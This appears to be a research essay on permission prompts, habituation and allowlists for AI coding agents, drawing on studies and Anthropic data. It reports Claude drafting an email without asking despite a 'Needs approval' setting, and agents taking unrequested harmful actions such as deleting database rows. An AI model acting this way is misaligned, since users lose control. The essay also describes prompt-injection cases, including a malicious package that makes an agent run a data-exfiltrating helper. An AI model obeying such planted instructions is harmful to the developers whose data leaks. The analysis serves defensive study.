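Each warning reduced the odds that a student would reject a risky app by less than 3%. But the average student saw 71 warnings over three weeks, enough to lower the odds from 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. After a day or more without warnings, the odds of rejecting the next risky app were about twice as high, though this estimate is imprecise.

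None of the students was harmed by a risky app, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, which is a different process from habituation. Vance and colleagues point out that this was equally true of both groups. Such learning could explain why the students with changing warnings fell from 87% to 76%, but it can't easily explain why the others ended 21 points lower than that, a difference that probably comes from attention.

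The experiment was artificial in other ways. Android has no permission for selling a user's browsing data, and students had to install three apps a day whether they wanted them or not. But heeding the warnings should have been easy in some respects, because the students knew the rule, knew what they could lose, and could pick another app. Many were still ignoring the warnings within three weeks, though they saw fewer than five a day.

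Changing a prompt's appearance is therefore an easy but limited improvement. It makes people look at the prompt, but it can't help a user whose compliance budget has run out. It might also make fake prompts harder to recognise, since users would no longer know what a real one looks like, but the experiments did not test for this.

### When prompts work

Whether people heed a prompt seems to depend on how often prompts appear, how many are false alarms, how clearly they state the consequences, and whether the user has a safe alternative. Frequency has the strongest experimental support. The evidence for the other three comes more from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways.

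#### Frequency

Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had become used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, even though they could consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this effect. Android users receive nearly 26 notifications a day, according to a study that Vance and colleagues cite, so a designer who counts only security prompts will underestimate the problem.

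Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting the number of warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. Felt and colleagues similarly recommend that Android stop showing permissions that carry no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device. In later work that Wijesekera and colleagues cite, Felt proposed asking about only 16% of Android's permissions while an app is running. Data from the 36 phones suggest that even this would produce far too many prompts unless prompting also depended on the situation in which an app asked for permission.

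#### False alarms

When a prompt is usually a false alarm, users learn that harm is unlikely, so refusing seems less worthwhile. This may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of browser warning. Browsers show malware and phishing warnings for sites that somebody has identified as dangerous, while an SSL warning may only mean that the site's owner forgot to renew a certificate.

People may then apply what they have learned to warnings where it doesn't hold. In another study that Vance and colleagues summarise, participants remembered how they had answered earlier browser warnings and gave the same answers to new ones, even when the risk had changed. In a third, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those said it was because they saw warnings every day.

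False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches every malicious request but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would raise about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. Asking the user about those 11 is much better than asking about all 1,000, but the right answer would still usually be "yes".

#### Clear consequences

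Android's permissions mostly named a resource, such as "full Internet access", so users had to work out what an app might do with it. Felt and colleagues recommend stating the risk instead, for example that the app may use up the user's data plan. The new UAC designs suggest that better wording can greatly improve understanding, but understanding doesn't guarantee a good decision. Students in the app store experiment knew what the risky permissions meant and, at the end, rated their concern about them at 6 out of 7 on average, yet many had approved them.

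When the developer is asked whether her agent may connect to the package maintainer's domain, the prompt names a resource, much as Android's prompts did. It would be more informative to tell her that any program in the sandbox could then send her files there. But the maker of the software that shows the prompt can describe only what the permission makes possible, and cannot know whether this package is malicious.

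#### A safe alternative

The browser warnings probably did so much better partly because users usually lost little by heeding them. Someone looking for her bank, for example, can close a phishing page and go to the real site. Early Android users had to give up an app if they disliked any of its permissions, and UAC users who refused a prompt had to abandon whatever they had just asked the computer to do. However, none of these studies varied what users lost by refusing while keeping everything else the same.

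In comments on Microsoft's announcement, several UAC users asked for a button that would run a program without administrator rights, so they wouldn't have to choose between trusting it completely and not using it. Another reader replied that many programs would crash without those rights. A safe alternative has to let the user finish what she was doing, and the designer of a prompt often can't provide one. For example, when a test needs a package that has no other permitted source, denying the request leaves the developer with a failing test.

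## How people answer permission prompts from AI agents

Coding agents prompt their users far more often than phones or browsers did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day to answer these prompts. The students in the app store experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day. Android also had a fixed set of permissions, so its designers could explain each one in advance. An agent writes a new command for each step, and the user has to work out what the command does.

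### Approval rates

Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and a 97% rate in August. It didn't say how many users or prompts either figure covered, so the cause of the rise is unclear. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests they disliked. According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent even more freedom. If Anthropic counts only prompts somebody answered, its rates exclude those sessions.

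Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Like the approval rates for User Account Control, the 97% can't show how well users judge requests. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, five of which are dangerous. Here are three ways she might answer them:

| How she answers | Harmless commands refused | Dangerous commands refused | Approval rate |
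|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only what is dangerous | 0 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Reads everything, and also refuses harmless commands she doesn't want | 25 | 5 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | About 30 | 0.15 on average | 97% |

Someone who could judge danger perfectly would approve more prompts than Claude Code's users do. A developer who refuses prompts at random would have the same approval rate as one who reads every prompt, but she would have an 86% chance of approving all five dangerous commands.

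Users reject plans more often than commands. Claude Code can describe how it intends to do a task and ask for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't simply approve whatever the agent shows them. But they usually reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it seems dangerous, and they can easily compare a plan in plain language with what they had in mind. The 39% rate therefore doesn't mean that users should refuse more commands.

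Independent data also suggest that users often intervene. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. The rates were similar in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. These developers were early adopters, and a language model did most of the labelling, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users.

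Most of this pushback is about results. Someone who tells the agent that a test still fails may never have looked at the commands the agent ran to fix it.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out whether users notice dangerous requests, somebody has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this by having a research vendor plant one in each session:

1. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects.
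2. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.
3. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.
4. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, the model that allows or blocks actions in auto mode, on the same commands. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

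| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about 2 percentage points either way. If the developer in the earlier example blocked dangerous commands at this rate, she would approve about four of the five on average.

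The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If both had checked every command, the number blocked would have risen from 937 to 943. Perhaps the commands the reviewer missed also looked less alarming to people.

The announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3% of them, roughly the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they were paying some attention, but far too little. The reviewer's score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often it blocked harmless commands, because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%.

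#### How far the result applies to real work

The testers risked nothing of their own and, like participants in other laboratory studies, may have felt protected. A developer with her customers' data on the machine might check more carefully. But the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made it easier to catch, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look ordinary.

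Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the result could mean that one person in seven catches every dangerous command or that everyone catches one in seven. In the first case, a company could find its careful employees and have them approve the risky requests. In the second, it couldn't, because no employee would be more reliable than the others.

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the result when it made the reviewer the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how obvious the danger was. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of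 Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides some support. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and, according to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), explicitly approved most of the overreach.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users had real work to lose, so the comparison avoids the main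 weakness of the test. But they chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average.

Neither comparison shows how the reviewer would do against someone who checks every command properly. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for such a user.

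### Why testers blocked less later in a session

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The difference looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people.

Only testers with long sessions could reach 50 prompts. They may have got that far because they approved everything quickly, and if so, they might have blocked just as little at the start. The announcement doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. A fair comparison would include only testers who answered more than 50 prompts, each randomly assigned to see the dangerous command near the beginning or near the end.

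The size of the later group also matters. If it had 100 testers, 5 of them blocked the command, and the true rate is plausibly between 2% and 11%, which is still below 17%. If it had only 20, just one did, and chance could explain the whole difference.

The fall is about as large as habituation would predict. In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, each warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973. Starting from a 17% chance of blocking the command, 50 prompts at that rate would give odds of

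$$\frac{0.17}{0.83} \times 0.973^{50} \approx 0.052,$$

or a chance of about 5%. Such a close match is partly luck, since the students saw their warnings over three weeks on their phones and the testers saw theirs in one session. Like the students, the testers may also have learned that approving was safe, or they may have been tired and keen to finish.

If the testers became less careful as the prompts added up, an agent that prompted less often would get better answers. But if the testers with long sessions were careless from the start, fewer prompts would save them time without making them safer.

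### What users say they do

Users describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose several statements:

| Statement | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
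| I skim requests | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

The interviews suggest why people become less careful. One participant had worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that the agent was supposed to save time but needed a click every 10 seconds. A third, who does read the requests, called reading them exhausting. One participant approved requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

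Many users try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully when the agent tries to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights. This is a sensible way to use a limited compliance budget, but users must at least glance at every prompt to see which ones need a closer look. In the test, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command that should have stood out at a glance.

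Part of the gap may be real. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, which probably attracted people with strong views about permissions. Their respondents also described their own work, where mistakes would have consequences, though only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Another part probably comes from asking people to report on their own attention. Users who click through a prompt without reading it have little to remember, so they tend to recall the requests that made them stop. Salerno and colleagues think the reported share of users who have become less careful is probably an underestimate for this sort of reason. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since far more people claimed to pay close attention to permissions than claimed to read the requests carefully.

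People can also check something carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. They missed them because they ran general checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread the evidence when they found it.

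Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how vigilant people feel, what they do to check the agent's work, and whether their checks find the fault. Salerno's survey mostly measures the first two, by self-report, while Anthropic's test measures the third. Reviewing finished code differs from answering a permission prompt, but with prompts too, a respondent could truthfully say she reads requests carefully and still approve a dangerous one.

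### Prompts that show a command and hide its effects

Even attentive users can judge only what the prompt shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

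Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the approval was automatic, often because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give her enough information to decide. (A few reports involved both.)

Some prompts are hard to read. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for the old and new words. The command was harmless, but a user would need to know shell syntax to be sure of that.

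A short command, such as one that runs a project's tests, can reveal little about what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs a setup script. They also describe a user approving `cargo build`, the standard command for building a Rust program. If one of the program's dependencies is malicious, the build could read the key she uses to log in to other machines and change her shell's settings, but the prompt would look the same as for any other build.

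Willison gives an example similar to the developer's failing test. A malicious package comes with instructions to run a helper that fetches model files before running the tests. The helper is also malicious, and sends out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any automated reviewer could catch this, and it is hard to see how the developer could either. She would see a plausible command with a harmless name, in a task that does require downloads.

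The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works, and dramatic losses attract more attention than small ones. Zhong and colleagues also had an agent label most of the reports, though they reviewed its work. But the examples show that some prompts leave out information the user needs to make the decision, and reading those prompts more carefully can't supply it.

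Zhong and colleagues then tested agents on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check the code for errors deleted source files. Codex asked the user for permission in all 11 cases, but its prompts showed the command but not the damage it would do, so the researchers did not count them as preventing the damage.

The YoloFS file system shows the user what a command has done instead of asking her to predict it. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lists the affected files after each command. With this list, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still have rejected the changes. Rejecting changes can't reverse a leak, so YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads sensitive files.

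#### Giving the user more to go on

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better permission prompt leads to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

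The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
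| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When prompts gave more information, people approved fewer unsafe requests and refused only slightly more harmless ones. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for other factors, it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each version.

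Even with the short description, participants blocked 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's test. The experiments differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of Hossain's requests were unsafe, so participants had cause to suspect every request. They also made too few decisions to get into the habit of approving requests. The result is good evidence that describing the consequences helps people who are already watching for unsafe requests, but a developer on her fiftieth routine prompt may not read the description.

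She would also need 55 minutes a day to answer 100 prompts at 33 seconds each, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions.

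## How saved approvals widen the list

A developer who faces 100 permission prompts a day can avoid most of them by saving her answers. But she makes each decision only once, based on one command, and the saved entry may permit many others she never sees.

### What "don't ask again" saves

In Anthropic's example of a permission prompt, Claude Code asks to run a project's tests with `npm test`. The user can approve the command once, approve it and save a rule, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second option reads "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Because of the asterisk, the saved rule also covers `npm test` followed by any options or file names.

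Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file in the project's repository. The rule applies to every later session in that repository, including sessions in a subfolder or a second working copy of the project. It doesn't apply to the user's other projects, and it doesn't expire. Approvals for fetching pages from a domain work the same way, but an approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Approval for a shell command therefore lasts longer than approval to edit files, even though a shell command can edit files and do much else.

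One click can save several rules. If the agent chains commands in one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needs approval, up to five. If one of the commands changes to a folder outside the project, one of those rules lets the agent read that folder.

Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. This prevents hidden entries, but the user still has to work out what the rule could lead to. For example, a rule for running tests lets the agent run any code it writes into a test.

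None of the four options saves a refusal. The user can write a deny rule in her settings, but answering prompts can only lengthen the allowlist.

The same saved approval can have different effects in other agents. In OpenCode, saving approval of one commit allows every later `git commit` but no other git command. In Codex, an entry for the test command would also let the tests run outside the sandbox.

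### What people's settings files contain

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes.

Anthropic doesn't say what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, they total 48%, so nearly everyone with a rule allowed practically any shell command. If they are shares of the people with a rule, about 24% of active users allowed practically any shell command.

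Anthropic then says that "that share" is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. Judging by the sentence structure, this appears to mean the 49.5% of users with any shell allow rule. If so, the growth rate measures how quickly users are getting their first rule, not how quickly existing lists are becoming longer or looser. This rate also can't last, because at one point a week the share would reach 100% within a year.

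The 49.5% may not include everyone who has saved an approval, because Anthropic separately reports that 62% of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, in which the list restricts hardly anything. That figure is not the share of users who work without protection, because some of those sessions may have run in an isolated environment, as Anthropic recommends, and heavy users contribute more sessions.

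Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default, so it had a reason to emphasise how loose the lists had become. An outside count also found many loose lists. UpGuard (2026), a cybersecurity company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories on GitHub and counted what they allowed:

| What the entry allows without a prompt | Share of files |
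|---|---|
| Preparing files for a commit (`git add`) | 32.6% |
| Searching for files (`find`) | 29.0% |
| Recording changes in the project's history (`git commit`) | 24.5% |
| Deleting files (`rm`) | 22.2% |
| Downloading from or uploading to any address (`curl`) | 21.3% |
| Sending changes to a remote repository (`git push`) | 19.7% |
| Running any Python program | 14.5% |
| Running any JavaScript program with Node | 14.4% |
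| Starting a new shell, which can run any command | 2.6% |

These files come from an unusual group of projects because, as UpGuard acknowledges, developers normally keep this settings file out of the repositories they share. Those who publish it may be less careful than most, or may be working on hobby projects where an accident would do little harm. The sample includes no private company code. UpGuard also counted files, though it sometimes calls them users, so a developer with ten public projects could appear ten times. People who have never saved a rule may have no such file, so the percentages don't describe them.

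UpGuard sells security products, so it has an interest in making the risks sound serious. It describes how an attacker could chain these permissions into a worm that spreads from one developer's repositories to another's, but it did not test such an attack. It also lists `find` as a dangerous entry because one of the command's options can start any other program. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an allow rule for `find` doesn't cover that option or the one that deletes files, so this entry permits less than UpGuard described.

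The two counts can be compared roughly. At most 31.5% of UpGuard's files contain any of the last three entries in the table, and that assumes no file has more than one, so it would be surprising if nearly everyone with a rule had allowed practically any command by June. The lower reading of Anthropic's figures seems more likely, but the comparison can't settle it, because a user may have several files and an interpreter rule in only one, and there are other interpreters besides these.

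Only 1.1% of UpGuard's files contained a deny rule. UpGuard treats this as a serious omission, which it is for a user who has allowed every shell command. A user with a short, narrow list needs deny rules less, because Claude Code in Manual mode already prompts before most unlisted commands.

### A rough growth rate

A settings file collected on one day doesn't show how fast it grew. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer receives 20 requests a week, approves 97% of them and saves 10% of her approvals. The number of new entries is

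$$20 \times 0.97 \times 0.10 \approx 1.9 \text{ a week,}$$

or about 100 a year if she removes none. Only the 97% comes from data. The approval rate hardly affects the result, since a developer who approved 93% would still add about 97 entries a year. Saving 20% of her approvals instead of 10% would double the growth.

The calculation assumes that each saved approval adds one entry, but Claude Code may save up to five. It also leaves out the prompts that saved entries prevent. If each new entry reduced later requests by 0.5%, the developer would add about 80 entries in the first year and 60 in the second. A broad entry would reduce requests far more, so a list may stop growing either because it covers her usual work or because it permits nearly everything.

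### A shorter list that permits more

The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a list allows. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a programmer describes finding 226 entries in one project's Claude Code settings, saved from approvals of individual commands. Some included a complete search query or an access token. An entry that specific matches little besides the original command, so it lengthens the list but prevents few prompts. During one software release, the programmer received fourteen prompts for the same log-reading command, despite having approved it repeatedly.

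In five minutes, the programmer replaced the 226 entries with one that allowed every shell command and added three deny rules against deleting the whole disk or the home folder. This made the list 98% shorter but turned it from a default-deny list into a blocklist. One deny rule ended in a wildcard, so it also blocked that deletion command for any folder given by its full path. The agent could still delete a project without a prompt by giving a relative path.

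The same programmer had also written a list of over 80 patterns by hand, but replaced it with the same broad rule. The list was already loose, since it allowed every Python and Node command. The programmer gave it up because prompts kept appearing for lines that chained several allowed commands, and concluded that Claude Code checks the whole line against its rules rather than each command separately.

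This conflicts with Anthropic's current documentation, which describes how Claude Code splits such lines and checks each command. The documentation also suggests another explanation for the prompts. Claude Code can ask for approval when a line changes folders and then runs git, because git may run scripts stored in the new folder. The example in *Stop asking me* is a line of that kind. The programmer may have mistaken a deliberate safeguard for a fault before removing nearly all the others.

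The programmer also publishes the short list as a template for teams to add to their shared repositories. Anyone who copies it and marks the project folder as trusted would start with every shell command allowed, without having approved any of them.

### Android's SELinux policy

Researchers have tracked permission lists in older software for years, so it is possible to compare the lists' length with what they permitted. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) studied the rules that Android uses to restrict its own processes. Android enforces these rules with SELinux, a security component that refuses any action no rule allows. Google maintains the main list, phone manufacturers add to it, and ordinary users never see it.

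An SELinux rule can cover many actions because it may name groups or use wildcards. Im and colleagues therefore broke every rule down into what they call boxes. A box is one kind of process performing one operation on one kind of object, such as the camera service reading a certain type of file. A rule that lets three kinds of process perform four operations on five kinds of file covers $3 \times 4 \times 5 = 60$ boxes.

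Im and colleagues analysed 16,100 changes that developers made between January 2012 and August 2018. In one early change, the number of rules fell from 1,000 to 200, while the number of boxes rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. A Google engineer had put every kind of process into a group called "unconfined", which could do almost anything, and removed the specific rules that this made redundant. The engineer wrote that the change would stop the policy from blocking actions, and that Google would tighten the rules over time. Im and colleagues suspect that Google was under pressure to ship new versions quickly, but they found no document confirming this.

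This resembles the programmer's one-line allowlist, except that Google later tightened its rules. This took about a year and a half, and Android 6.0 no longer used the unconfined group. Several changes during that time sharply reduced the number of boxes while the number of rules stayed about the same, so counting only rules would have missed both the loosening and the tightening.

After mid-2015, the numbers of rules and boxes both grew roughly exponentially. Much of this growth came from new needs. Google added a layer of software between Android and the manufacturers' hardware, and split broad services into smaller ones, each needing its own rules.

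This division could make the list longer and stricter at the same time. In 2015 a researcher reported Stagefright, a flaw in Android's media software that let attackers run their own code with elevated privileges. Early the next year, Google split the media server into several services. The numbers of rules and boxes for media software rose sharply, but each new service had fewer privileges than the old server, and none could write ordinary files any more. So even the number of boxes doesn't reliably measure danger, because it rises whenever a list distinguishes more kinds of process.

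Some of the growth looks more like carelessness. Developers commonly used a tool called audit2allow to turn refusals recorded in a system log into allow rules. This is similar to clicking "don't ask again", except that a developer could do it for many refusals at once. The resulting rules were often untidy. At one point, 23 different rules gave Android's main system process the same permission to search a folder, so withdrawing it would have meant changing all 23. Im and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overlap was deliberate.

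### Content Security Policies over seven years

Website owners maintain a similar list when they use Content Security Policy to specify which hosts may supply scripts for their pages. Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, tracked these policies on 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. The median number of listed script sources stayed fairly stable, but the longest lists grew, and by 2018 some sites trusted over 200 sources.

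The typical list therefore didn't get longer, but it wasn't necessarily strict. A single entry could permit scripts from every encrypted web address, which is looser than a list of 200 named hosts. From 2017 onwards, the hosts that sites listed were also less popular on average. Roth and colleagues consider this a weakness because they assume that popular sites usually have more resources for security.

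Airbnb's history shows that a company can revise a list many times without making it tighter. Airbnb began testing a policy in November 2014 with 17 permitted hosts, and had 21 by the following March. A day later it allowed every encrypted address. Between May 2015 and December 2017, it changed the policy 222 times, each time adding or removing approvals for scripts written directly into the page, but it kept the entry that admitted every encrypted host. Airbnb settled on a limited list in March 2018, which had 33 hosts by the end of the study.

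GitHub's list became shorter for a better reason. It started with five hosts in 2013, including an outside analytics service. GitHub stopped using that service and moved its scripts to its own domains, and eventually it needed only one entry, so it could safely remove the others. A developer could similarly keep copies of the packages she needs on one server she controls, so that her agent needs to reach only one domain instead of several.

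Roth and colleagues had trouble working out why most lists changed. They examined 106 changes to Airbnb's list of hosts and could connect only 25 to changes in the archived pages, even after following links from the start page. The other changes may have been made for pages the researchers didn't visit, or because outside scripts had begun loading further scripts.

Neglect was easier to identify in a few cases. Nine domains expired after a site listed them, another seven weren't registered while they were on a list, and eleven appeared to be typing errors. These entries, together with domains that pointed to private network addresses, affected 50 of the 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, or 13%.

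A growing list may also lead people to abandon the protection. Of 63 sites that stopped restricting scripts, 25 had been adding more and more outside sources. Roth and colleagues think maintaining the list had probably become too much work, but they inferred this from the policies and didn't ask the sites why they stopped.

### New needs and leftover permissions

Researchers can separate new needs from neglect only by checking whether anyone still uses a permission. Wei, Gomez and colleagues did this in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012) for 237 popular Android apps, using 1,703 versions released over at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes in Android itself explained fewer than 2% of the additions, so almost all the growth came from developers' own decisions.

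The researchers then used an analysis tool to find apps that requested permissions they never used. Developers were more likely to let unneeded permissions build up than to clear them out. Over the period, 19.6% of the apps went from having no unused permissions to having some, while 11.6% went the other way. Another 25.2% had unused permissions throughout, so 44.8% of the apps requested more than they needed at the end of the study. Many additions must still have served real features, since most apps gained permissions and over half of all apps ended with none unused.

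Wei and colleagues also found that 62.6% of the Android apps that manufacturers install before selling a phone never changed their permissions, compared with 15.7% of the popular apps that users install themselves. But 66% of the preinstalled apps requested permissions they didn't use, so their stability is not a sign of restraint.

The popular apps had all lasted three years with regular updates, so they may have added more features than most. A later, broader study by Taylor and Martinovic (2016) also found that apps often added permissions. It used quarterly snapshots of Google's app store over a year and covered only permissions that guard sensitive data. In each quarter, 13.8% of the apps that received an update requested additional ones.

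App developers declare permissions for a product, while a user saves an approval to get through the task in front of her. Many of her tasks will never come up again, so her list might collect unneeded entries even faster than a developer's. There is little evidence about agents' own files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public repositories and found that developers had never revised 58% of them after adding them. Most of these files contain instructions rather than saved approvals, and the newest had existed too briefly to need revision. Madatha also proposes a tool for managing such files, and so has an interest in showing that people neglect them.

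He also found signs of copying. About 10% of the files were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. If people copy allowlists in the same way, some entries will reflect the needs of a project the new user has never seen.

Google had engineers who could spend a year and a half tightening Android's rules, but the developer who saved an entry for her package maintainer's domain has no one else to tighten hers. The entry stops further prompts about that domain, so nothing in her ordinary work reminds her to reconsider it.

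## Letting rules or a model decide instead of the user

A user who is tired of prompts can write general rules before the agent starts work, or let a model decide each request, instead of saving approvals one at a time. Both options reduce the number of prompts and depend less on her attention when a request arrives. But a rule may not suit later requests, and a model may misjudge what she wants.

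### What proposals and products offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve required little work from the user, eleven defined their rules in precise formal terms, and twelve enforced the rules without relying on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three aims, which are hard to combine because users find it easiest to write in ordinary language, and a model usually has to translate that into rules.

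The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These tended either to prompt the user often or to let a model make the decisions, with little user insight or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

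The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who had picked "Needs approval" would not have known that a model was deciding for her. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so she couldn't stop the model from deciding without losing the tool.

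Five agents from two companies are a small sample. The researchers also had to infer how the agents worked from their behaviour, because the companies don't publish the code.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode also lets a model decide, but the user can see that it is on and turn it off. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. In an update dated October 22, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps the following week.

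When the agent requests an action in auto mode, Claude Code handles it as follows:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can check and undo with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, page fetches and changes to files outside the project.
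4. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
5. If it does object, it considers the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides.
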